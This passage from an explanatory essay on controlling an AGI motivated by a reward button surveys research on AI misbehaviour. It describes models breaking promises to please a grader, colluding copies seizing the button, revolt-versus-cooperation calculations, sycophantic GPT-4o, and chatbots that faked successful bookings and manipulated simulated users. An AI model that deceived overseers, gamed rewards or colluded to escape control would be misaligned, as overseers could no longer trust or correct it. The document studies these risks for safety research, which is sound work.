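The main comparison used four *checkpoints*, copies saved at different stages of a training run for OpenAI's model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so none of these checkpoints is the o3 that the public used. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The growth was clear on some tests, but results were mixed on two of the four main ones.

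The late checkpoint also mentioned the planted beliefs more often in its written reasoning, so it might simply have remembered them better. When the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the beliefs correctly, the average gap still very probably grew. But on ten of the 14 tests, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, which weakens the check.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one test, a model needs administrator rights to finish a coding task, and to get them it must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool. It then needs that tool to finish the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

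| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the grader rewarded completion rather than honesty, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high for the late checkpoint and about twice as high for the early one. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the change in its behaviour came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. It then kept its promises even though OpenAI's leadership preferred completion in the same documents. An evaluator who saw only those kept promises would have called the model honest.

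The documents described situations much like this test, which probably made the beliefs easier to apply. The same copies showed a similar pattern in a second test, where a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report.

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests by editing them. It had rewarded the models for passing without checking how they did so. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, this training raised gpt-oss-120b's average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned more than how to edit them. However, a model can cheat without thinking about a grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive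 Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the study, Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may just learn to mark difficult tests as ones to skip.

The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably. If a new model showed no gap, they couldn't easily tell whether it ignored its grader or had failed to absorb the beliefs.

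### When training selects for thinking about reward

A system can earn high reward without thinking about reward, as Turner argued with his trash collector example. The 2026 essay *Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model of when training would favour a system that does think about it. The model divides attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on ordinary skill. Both kinds improve with practice and can eventually do equally well. Training in a single environment can favour reasoning about reward if such reasoning starts out more successful and ordinary skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if the reasoning improves much faster than ordinary skill.

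The standard equation for a learner that gradually increases its average reward shows why the starting point matters. Let p be the probability that the learner reasons about reward on a given attempt, and let z be the logarithm of p / (1 − p). If R₁ is its average reward when it does so and R₀ its average reward when it doesn't, then (with the learning rate set to 1)

dz/dt = p · (1 − p) · (R₁ − R₀)

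When p is tiny, the learner rarely uses this kind of reasoning, so z barely changes even if the reasoning works well. To raise p from 1% to 50%, the advantage R₁ − R₀ summed over training time must reach about 108. Starting from 0.1%, it must reach about 1,013.

If one environment supplies a total advantage of 1 before ordinary skill catches up, reasoning about reward remains rare in that environment. But if the habit carries over fully from one environment to the next, while ordinary skill doesn't, about 108 environments are enough in the first case and about 1,013 in the second. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship. More varied training can make up for reasoning about reward being rarer at the start, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

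A reward button might have a similar effect. If an AGI designs solar cells, writes apps and runs a business, its projects have little in common except that the overseer presses the button at the end. In the earlier worked example, rewarding ten different tasks raised the value of the press well above that of any one task.

No one has confirmed the model's assumptions by experiment. The essay calls some of them unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at the task in the ordinary way doesn't help a learner that reasons about reward. One reader objected that the model leaves out how hard each skill is to learn, and that arithmetic also carries over to many environments without being a form of reward-seeking. The o3 results fit the essay's hypothesis but don't test it, because the researchers didn't compare narrow training with varied training.

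Another reader imagined a fitness assistant like Silver and Sutton's that forces its user to exercise forever by threatening to kill them. The assistant could do this to raise the measured numbers, without aiming at its own reward signal, so it might pass a test for reward-seeking.

### Wanting to be selected

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the argument beyond reward. Training and deployment select among systems, and a system may come to pursue whatever gets it selected. That could be a high score on the current task, or continued use by the developer, even at the expense of its score. Redwood Research calls a system that pursues continued use an *influence-seeker*. A schemer also seeks to be selected, but only as a means to some longer-term goal.

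In what Redwood Research calls an *honest test*, the developer truthfully offers a system full control of its own training on an isolated computer, to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows that the developer will then refuse to deploy it, while an influence-seeker would decline because it wants to be deployed.

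To test an AGI trained with a reward button, the overseer could give a copy its own working button and promise not to interfere. Under Byrnes's plan for a visible button, she wants the copy to press it all day, because the plan requires an AGI that wants presses. She would have more reason to worry if the copy went back to work, because it might love the work or might be trying to stay in use. With a hidden button, the builder hopes the copy won't press it, but restraint is just as ambiguous.

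Honest tests work only if the system believes the developer's offer. She can build a reputation for keeping promises, but the system might still expect her to interrupt and retrain it as soon as it misbehaves. If she retrains it to pass the test, it may learn only that such offers are never real. Redwood Research warns that removing every system that visibly seeks reward could leave a developer with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to detect. A developer who keeps finding misaligned systems may have to choose between deploying one anyway, training away the warning signs, and falling behind competitors. The argument rests on idealised cases, and Redwood Research expects real systems to have mixed motives.

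### Testing a learner that keeps learning

The o3 checkpoints are language models, whereas a brain-like AGI would score plans with a value function. The 87% figure is therefore almost no evidence of how strongly such an AGI would follow the button, but a builder could borrow the experiment's design. Byrnes's AGI is supposed to learn about the world from videos before anyone presses the button, so the builder could show two copies different videos about what the overseer rewards, then give both the same task.

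She would have to test quickly, because a brain-like AGI, unlike the models in the study, would keep learning during the tests and would start correcting a false belief the first time an expected button press didn't come. Devaluation would change the AGI even more, because it removes the desire it is meant to detect. But a builder can copy an AGI, test the copy and leave the original unchanged, which Adams and Dickinson couldn't do with the rats they made ill.

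But the original AGI keeps learning after the test. If it takes a shortcut the following week and the overseer rewards the work without noticing, it could develop a desire that the copy never had. Redwood Research also expects some systems' goals to change as the systems reflect on them, and thinks these changes could spread between copies through shared memory or further training. Even a perfectly accurate test would therefore apply only to the AGI as it was when the builder copied it.

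The AGI may also realise that it is in a test. Højmark and colleagues used other AI models to scan about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected someone had planted its beliefs, then reviewed the most suspicious cases by hand. They found one such answer, in which a cheating model wondered whether the supposed rules about grading were a red herring. The scan could detect only doubts that a model wrote down, and the researchers aren't sure that their method will work on more capable models. A builder can erase a copy's memory of earlier tests, but an AGI that has read about this research might still recognise a new test.

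## Paying for work with button presses

Suppose an AGI wants its reward button pressed and can't yet get presses by cheating. Byrnes expects that its overseer could still get a huge amount of useful work out of it, even though it doesn't care about her long-term interests. His example in *Reward button alignment* is offering the AGI presses in exchange for making money.

The overseer gives the AGI a bank account with $100,000 in it and promises to press the button if she can later withdraw $1 billion from the account. After the withdrawal, she will wait a year before pressing it and use that time to look for law-breaking or other "funny business". She alone decides what counts as funny business, so the AGI should ask her beforehand if it isn't sure.

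Byrnes assumes that the AGI believes its supervisor, wants only button presses, and can't brainwash her, steal the button or send out a copy of itself to gather power. He admits that this is rather implausible for a system that can make a billion dollars by itself, and says a less ambitious job, such as making a successful app, would work just as well as an example.

### What each term of the offer does

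The overseer can check whether the bank pays out the withdrawal, so she doesn't have to judge the AGI's business plan and can't reject a good strategy because it looks odd to her. But the balance doesn't show where the money came from.

An all-or-nothing target also encourages gambling. Once the AGI has $500 million, it will stake all of it on a coin toss if it thinks slower growth has less than an even chance of reaching the billion. The overseer can lose only $100,000, but the AGI's lenders and customers may lose much more. Employers deal with a version of this problem. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) points out that most hedge fund traders are cautious with their own wealth, so their employers design bonuses that encourage them to take the risks that suit the fund. An overseer could similarly give more presses for larger profits instead of a single press for reaching a billion.

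The year's delay gives harm time to surface. Byrnes thinks she needs no special skill at overseeing AIs, because she can hire lawyers and accountants, and the police or the public may notice anything subtler. How good these checks have to be depends on how hard the job is to do honestly. Suppose the AGI has a chance h of succeeding honestly and a 90% chance of succeeding by fraud, and the checks catch a share c of frauds. Fraud is then the better bet if

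0.9 · (1 − c) > h

If the AGI has a 5% chance of making the billion honestly, the checks must catch more than 94% of frauds for honesty to be its better strategy. If it has a 50% chance of making a successful app honestly, the checks need to catch only about 45%. The smaller job is therefore safer even if the AGI is no less capable.

The AGI loses nothing if the harm surfaces after thirteen months. A longer wait before the press would catch more harm, but only works if the AGI cares about a press that far away. If a press loses half its value to the AGI with each week of delay, a press a year away is worth (1/2)⁵² of a press now, which is practically nothing. One reader of Byrnes's post thinks that reward-seeking AIs might be easier to manage for a while than AIs that scheme for long-term goals, but would try to keep a reward-seeking AI from caring about anything beyond its current training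 episode. An overseer couldn't motivate that AI with a press a year later.

The supervisor's discretion over what counts as funny business protects her against loopholes. If she wrote a list of forbidden acts, the AGI could look for harmful acts that the list left out. But the same discretion lets her refuse to press the button for honest work, or demand more when she sees how easily the AGI made its first billion.

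The supervisor needs a record of kept promises because the less an AI trusts people to keep their word, the more they have to offer, as Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* explains. An AI has good reasons for distrust. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes it as very vulnerable because people control so much of what it believes, so an AGI that remembers receiving a hundred promised presses might wonder whether someone wrote those memories.

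*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends paying soon, in a form that the AI can verify and nobody can take back. A button press given as soon as the work is done meets these conditions. A press due after a year of checks doesn't, because the delay protects the overseer but leaves the AGI with only her promise. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests a remedy in which the developer signs a contract with a person who can sue if the AI isn't paid. The AI would have to trust that person and the courts, but the courts wouldn't have to recognise AI rights.

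### Work that nobody can check

The results of many jobs are hard to check. An overseer can run an app or measure a solar cell's efficiency, but she can't easily test advice on national strategy. One taxonomy separates what people might buy from an AI into things they can verify immediately and those they can verify only in hindsight. An AI can give immediately verifiable evidence of its own misalignment, for example by pointing out a flaw it planted in some code and showing how the flaw would let it escape. Some research can be verified only later, as can a promise not to take over.

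Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares an AI that wants reward to a hungry dog. The dog may obey well while the trainer watches and controls the food, but hunger makes it less inclined to help when it is out of the trainer's sight or someone has spilled food nearby. Similarly, a strong desire for button presses makes an AGI more useful when the overseer can check its work, but less trustworthy when she can't.

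Writing a plan for aligning stronger AIs is a job of the second kind, and probably the most tempting thing to ask for. If the AGI found a better way to align its successors, the button would have to work only until then. The overseer would promise to press the button if she was happy with the plan.

Byrnes's main worry is that the AGI could give the supervisor a plan that convinces her but won't work. She presses the button when she is convinced, so a persuasive but flawed plan earns as much reward as a sound one. Specialists can't settle whether a plan is sound, because they disagree. Byrnes mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent alignment researchers who differ strongly on what a good plan would look like. He thinks it is very hard for a third party to work out who is right.

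Even a fairly careful overseer would often accept flawed plans. Suppose that one in a hundred plausible-looking plans would work, and that she accepts 90% of the sound plans and 10% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 plans, she would accept 9 sound ones and 99 flawed ones, so a plan she accepts has only about an 8% chance of working. This assumes that the plans reach her at random. An AGI that wants the button pressed would look for the plans she is most likely to accept, and most of those it found could be flawed because flawed plans are so much more common.

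The year's wait doesn't help much here, because a flaw may appear only when someone builds the stronger AI, and by then it may be too late to withhold a press.

Forethought suggests paying for such work only when people can evaluate it, examining randomly chosen parts in depth, or keeping the AI unsure of how much people can check. Good work is then the AI's better option if

P(paid for good work) > P(revolt succeeds, or paid for bad work)

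This leaves out the time the work takes. If a sound plan takes ten years and a flawed one takes a week, the AGI could submit about 500 flawed plans in the time it takes to produce a sound one. The overseer would have to penalize the AGI for rejected plans, for example by refusing to look at another plan for a year.

The AGI might also have its own reason to want a sound plan. According to the taxonomy, neither people nor an early misaligned AI can be confident that later AIs will share their goals, so both could gain from preventing a later AI from taking over. A hostile successor could take the button from an AGI that wants it pressed. But an obedient successor might leave the AGI with no work and no way to earn presses, so the overseer would also have to promise to keep pressing the button after the AGI retires.

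Redwood Research suggests a different approach to work that is hard to check. Developers would give the AI nearly everything it wants that is cheap to provide, whatever the quality of its work, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. An AI that mostly wants to help but also wants high scores could then stop worrying about its score and do the research properly. Byrnes's AGI is different because its builder has removed its other motives as far as possible. Once it had enough presses, it would have little reason to do the research well, or at all.

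### Two copies in a debate

Byrnes suggests that the overseer could instead run two copies of the AGI, have one write a plan and the other explain why the plan is bad, and press the button for whichever copy is more convincing. The critic is as capable as the planner and earns a press by exposing mistakes, so the overseer only has to judge whether a particular objection is right, rather than find the mistakes herself.

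Debate has helped people judge answers in experiments with language models. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue over questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. However, the debaters could support their claims with quotations that the judges knew were genuine. A debate about an AI that nobody has built would have no such text to quote.

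Byrnes finds debate more interesting in this setting than he used to, but he still doesn't think it would work. The copies compete for one press, yet both would gain far more by getting control of the buttons. In an even contest, each copy can expect half a press. Let N be the number of presses each would get from a button under its own control, and let s be the chance that they could get control by working together. If a copy values N presses N times as much as one, working together is better for it when

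s · N > 0.5

If N is 1,000, any chance above 0.05% is enough. An AGI serving as judge would have the same interest if it also had a button. The critic could help by ignoring a flaw in the plan that would later give both copies an opening. Byrnes expects they would find it easier to subvert the arrangement, perhaps by persuading someone to let them onto the internet, than to solve alignment and explain the solution to a human.

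The overseer could offer either copy a press for exposing a plot. Forethought lists revealing signs of collusion among the jobs worth paying AIs to do, and suggests using a critic with different weights (the numbers an AI learns in training) instead of a copy. A critic with a different history might be less able to predict what the planner would do, and so less willing to rely on the planner. But the AGI would still value one press for informing less than a 1% chance of a thousand presses, unless the first press nearly satisfied it.

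### Bostrom's reward tokens

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a scheme for such an easily satisfied AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that *Reward button alignment* quotes at length. He first imagines an AI whose final goal is that nobody ever presses a certain red button in a bunker. The button could be made of Play-Doh, because the goal concerns only whether it is pressed, not what pressing it does. The AI will cooperate as long as it believes that doing so makes a press less likely.

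In Bostrom's refinement, the AI wants a stream of secret numbers that serve as reward tokens. People generate the numbers before they create the AI. They then build its motivation system with ciphers that only those numbers unlock. The AI can recognise a token but can't produce one by tampering with its own reward. The operator stores the tokens where she can quickly destroy them if the AI tries to seize them, and hands them out at a steady rate while it cooperates.

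The AI's *utility*, a measure of how much it values an outcome, has an upper limit, here set to 1. The first token provides 99% of this, and each later token provides 99% of whatever remains, so two tokens give 0.9999. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to this part of the book, explains that with such heavy discounting, long-term plans aren't worth the short-term risk of detection.

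Suppose the AI believes that a revolt carries a 2% risk of losing the next token, that cooperation carries a 1% risk, and that losing a token ends the stream. At best, a successful revolt gives it every token. For cooperation, it is enough to count the next token alone:

- revolt: at most 0.98 · 1 = 0.98
- cooperation: at least 0.99 · 0.99 = 0.9801

On this cautious estimate, cooperation is only slightly better. If the AI also counts later tokens, each with the same 1% risk, cooperation is worth about 0.99. Cooperation is still better after every token because the remaining utility shrinks equally for both options.

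Bostrom also explains that the scheme could fail if the AI doubts that the operator will deliver the reward. She might change her mind, raise her standards, fall ill or fail to notice that the AI has done its part. If she fails to deliver it 3% of the time, and each failure ends the stream of rewards, cooperation is worth at most 0.97, so a revolt that succeeds 98% of the time is the better choice. Under Byrnes's billion-dollar offer, a year's delay and a judgement at the operator's sole discretion could easily create more than 3% doubt.

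These figures are for an AI that is almost certain to succeed if it revolts. An AI with a 50% chance of success would cooperate if it thought its chance of getting the next token was above 0.5/0.99, or about 50.5%. Redwood Research applies the same rule to AIs whose wants are easy to satisfy. Such an AI shouldn't revolt while its chance of success is below 0.99 times its confidence in getting the reward.

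Forethought gets a similar result with money. It considers an AI that has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised. If the AI values every extra dollar equally, people must offer it more than 98% of the universe, because a promised payment is worth only 51% of its full value to the AI. If the AI's utility from w dollars is instead 1 − e^(−0.01w), which rises steeply at first and then levels off, an offer of about $394 is enough.

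Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen utility function or final goal. Developers train an AI and then find out what goals it has learned, so they can't specify that the first token is worth 99% of everything. Forethought concedes that developers can't hit a precise target, but argues that they don't need to. If the AI were 10,000 times less cautious about money, the offer would rise to about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for a very capable AI's work.

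The builder controls the code that turns button presses into reward, so she could make each press after the first count for a hundredth of the one before. A million presses would then give hardly more reward than one. But the AGI chooses plans with its learned value function, and a takeover is unlike anything it has experienced, so she couldn't be sure that it would put such a low value on a million presses it got by seizing the button.

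An AGI that is nearly satisfied may also turn to whatever else it wants. After three of Bostrom's tokens, only a millionth of the original utility is left to gain, so even a slight desire for something else could determine what the AI does. Redwood Research warns that satisfying the harmless wants of an AI that is 10% ambitious could leave ambition as the main influence on its behavior, though the AI would still have its payments to lose. Forethought recommends paying in money or computing time instead of points, because an AI trained to be cautious about points might still take enormous risks for something else it values. The same concern applies to button presses, which are a kind of point.

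Byrnes would keep the secret tokens. A builder could make an AGI want them the same way she makes it want button presses, by giving it a few and following each with reward. She could also split control among N people, so that the AGI gets a token only if at least M of them agree. If three of five must agree, an AGI would have to win over or rob three people instead of one. Splitting control could also make payment more reliable. If each person is independently unavailable 10% of the time, payment fails about 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% for a single overseer. Byrnes thinks all this is only marginally better than a button on a wall, and that Bostrom's account of what could go wrong is still mostly valid.

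### Whether the arrangement is decent

Byrnes finds the scheme less clearly cruel than addicting a person to a drug, but whether it is cruel depends largely on what waiting for a press is like for the AGI, if it is like anything. If the AGI looks forward to presses but doesn't suffer without them, a withheld press resembles a bonus that an employee failed to earn. If it craves them, it will go on craving them throughout the year of checks that protects the public.

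Giving an AI a particular desire may not be wrong in itself, and *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* reports that Bostrom and Carl Shulman think it generally isn't. But the builder of a reward button also removes as many of the AGI's other potential pleasures as she can, then makes the one that remains depend on its work, whereas a person who dislikes her job can still enjoy her evenings.

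Button presses use few resources, so the overseer can't justify withholding them until the AI works as a way to save resources. The taxonomy suggests that if satisfying an AI takes very few resources, it may be immoral for its developers not to do so unconditionally. But if the overseer gave presses unconditionally, she would have little left to offer in return for work. Redwood Research proposes a compromise in which the AI gets most of what it wants for not undermining its developers and a small bonus for good work. This might make the AI lazier, though Redwood Research thinks a little extra training could correct that. Forethought says it may be right to pay AIs far more than is needed to prevent a revolt, because their interests may matter morally.

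An overseer could ask the AGI what it wants, but current models' answers are hard to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a guaranteed $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one trial it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it declined to choose. It generally denied having preferences of its own, and Mallen isn't sure how much to believe it. An AGI trained with a button would presumably ask for presses. Its reports of distress would also be hard to trust, because it would have a reason to make them whenever they led to a press.

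## Keeping the overseer from being flattered, deceived or manipulated

An AGI that wants button presses has a reason to slant everything it tells its overseer, not only its reports of distress. Because she presses when she judges the work to be good, it can earn more presses by improving either the work or her opinion of it. Suppose half of its designs are good, and she presses for 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It then gets a press for 60% of its designs. If it learns to make good designs 75% of the time, its press rate rises to 75%. If it instead learns to present bad designs so well that she presses for 60% of them, its press rate also rises to 75%. Both changes earn the same reward, and the dishonest one may be easier to learn.

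The AGI can influence her judgement in three ways, which leave different traces. It can please her with praise, agreement or a confident tone, and a colleague who reads the exchange has a fair chance of noticing. It can hide a failure or fake a success, which comes to light only when someone finds the missing facts. She would then wish she hadn't pressed. Or it can change what she believes and wants until she wants what it has to offer. She may then stand by her press with all the facts in front of her, and the only sign of trouble is that her standards used to be different. (Tampering with the button's wiring or code bypasses her judgement altogether and needs other defences.)

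### Pleasing the overseer

The clearest real case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean telling people what they want to hear.

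OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions that around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The model's scores on OpenAI's standard test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Its user trials are poorly suited to catching a model that has learned to collect thumbs-up, because one of their measures is thumbs-up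 and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data OpenAI had just added to the reward.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, not the thumbs data alone, combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. User feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI published no breakdown of how much each change contributed, so we can't tell from this episode how strongly approval alone would push a model towards flattery. The episode does suggest that a second source of reward can restrain flattery, and a builder who makes button presses the AGI's only reward loses that restraint.

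Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already produced more extreme behaviour in simulation. They further trained a small chatbot, which its developer had trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing users. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

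The researchers then made only 2% of users respond this way, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from clues about their character and encouraged only them. It scored about the same as before the training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Many of the clues were blatant, with descriptions implying that the users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers got similar results with other clues. All the users were simulated, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a chatbot to target such users, but not how often real people would reward it for doing so.

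Even a single overseer is more attentive at some times than at others. An AGI that had worked with her for months could learn to submit its weak designs late on Friday afternoons. Someone who inspected only the work it submitted on other days would find nothing wrong.

### Hiding failures and faking results

Faked results appeared early in research on human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used RLHF to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. People watched two short clips of the learner's behaviour and chose the better one. They had to judge less than 1% of what the learner did, and about 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

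OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. Nothing suggests that it meant to deceive anyone. The evaluators had approved of clips in which the hand looked right, and blocking the camera's view was an easy way to produce such clips. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. They could do this because they had noticed what the robot was doing and understood why it worked.

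Language models can hide things that are harder to spot. In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot tried to book a flight or something similar, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when they heard about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

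In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the work of language models before and after the models were trained with rewards meant to imitate human ratings. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. The training hardly improved the models at either task, but the raters judged their work correct more often.

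| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the models often contradicted themselves when arguing for a wrong answer. Afterwards, they invented more convincing evidence and kept their arguments consistent. Their faulty programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running a few simple tests of their own, which the programs often passed. The training reward explains some of this, because a program only had to pass two simple tests to earn it.

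These results are now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the finding, because they made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't deny that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users. The raters' mistakes were real, so the original study still shows that hurried people with some relevant skill will accept a lot of well-presented wrong work, but it is now weak evidence that ordinary training on human ratings teaches a model to produce such work.

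### Changing what the overseer believes or wants

A learner can also earn approval by changing the person who gives it. Williams and colleagues simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but it shows how a learner can get higher ratings by influencing a person's decision, without lying about its own work.

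Current AI systems are good at changing people's minds through text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain discuss a policy question with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Most of them later returned after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

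| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

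The AI seems to have won the policy discussions by providing much more information. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. People were also very bad at noticing false claims. How much they thought the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

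Unlike these participants, an overseer knows she is dealing with an AI that is trying to get something from her, and she can test some of its work, such as a solar cell, in ways that don't exist for an opinion on immigration. The result therefore applies mostly to decisions she can't settle by measurement, including which work to ask for and what standard to apply. She will also talk to her AGI for far longer than these policy conversations lasted, which was a median of 14 minutes.

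### When a learner can steer its teacher

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem mathematically. It considers a learner that must find out its reward function from people while it is already acting. In its example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. The child's career will be worth 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor", because that goal is harder to achieve. A child who knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" does best to ask her mother. She learns nothing by asking and has picked her own reward function.

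To define this generally, let h be a complete history of what the learner did and observed, and let P(R | h) be the probability that R is the right reward function, given that history. If the learner follows policy π, the average reward function it can expect to end up with is

Σₕ P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R

The learning process is *unriggable* if this average is the same for every policy, whatever has happened so far. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the learner can push the result towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

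A stricter condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, which means that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Here μ is one way the world might be. Facts about the world determine which reward function is right, and the learner's experience only helps it discover those facts. Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on what she believes about her parents.

| What the child believes | Result of asking her mother | Result of asking her father | Type of process |
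|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, but she doesn't know on what | Even chance of either career | Even chance of either career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Even chance of either career | Even chance of either career | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents answer independently, the child can't improve her odds by choosing whom to ask, but when they disagree, her choice still decides the answer. Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show how much harm this can do. A coin toss decides whether the learner plays white or black, and it is supposed to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is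 unriggable. The learner reverses the rule anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

A riggable process can make a learner act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses 1 point of reward for asking her mother, whichever career her mother names. She still asks her mother, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 she would get by asking her father. A learner may also refuse to ask. The researchers trained a simple program in a small grid where both parents would say "doctor". The program asked neither parent, which let it keep treating both careers as equally likely to be right, and went straight for the banker's money. It valued this at 4.9, but by the parents' standard the money was worth −0.1, and going straight for the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

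An overseer who hasn't yet decided how to judge a solar cell gives her AGI a similar opportunity. Suppose the AGI's design has a 90% chance of passing a laboratory demonstration and a 30% chance of passing a year-long outdoor test. If she chooses between the tests by tossing a coin, the AGI has a 60% chance of a button press. If it persuades her to use the demonstration, its chance rises to 90%. Persuading her would be worthwhile even if the lost design time lowered the chance of passing each test by 10 percentage points.

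Armstrong and colleagues propose using a counterfactual to remove the incentive to manipulate people. A learner told to maximise whatever reward function people will write in an envelope in an hour can gain by influencing what they write. It gains nothing by influencing them if it is told instead to maximise what they *would have written* had they never switched it on. However, the instruction has to be precise enough for a machine to follow, and the researchers concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

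With a reward button, the AGI wants presses rather than whatever is in the envelope, so the envelope would have to bind the overseer instead. She could choose the outdoor test before switching the AGI on, write it down and press the button strictly according to it. The AGI would then gain nothing by changing her mind about which test is best unless it could also persuade her to break her promise. In Byrnes's billion-dollar offer, the overseer's discretion protects against loopholes, though it also gives the AGI a reason to try to change her opinion of its tricks. A fixed rule gives up that protection. A partial solution is to let her use discretion only to refuse a press, so that lobbying can't earn the AGI a press for work that failed the written test.

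### More judges, later verdicts and AI checkers

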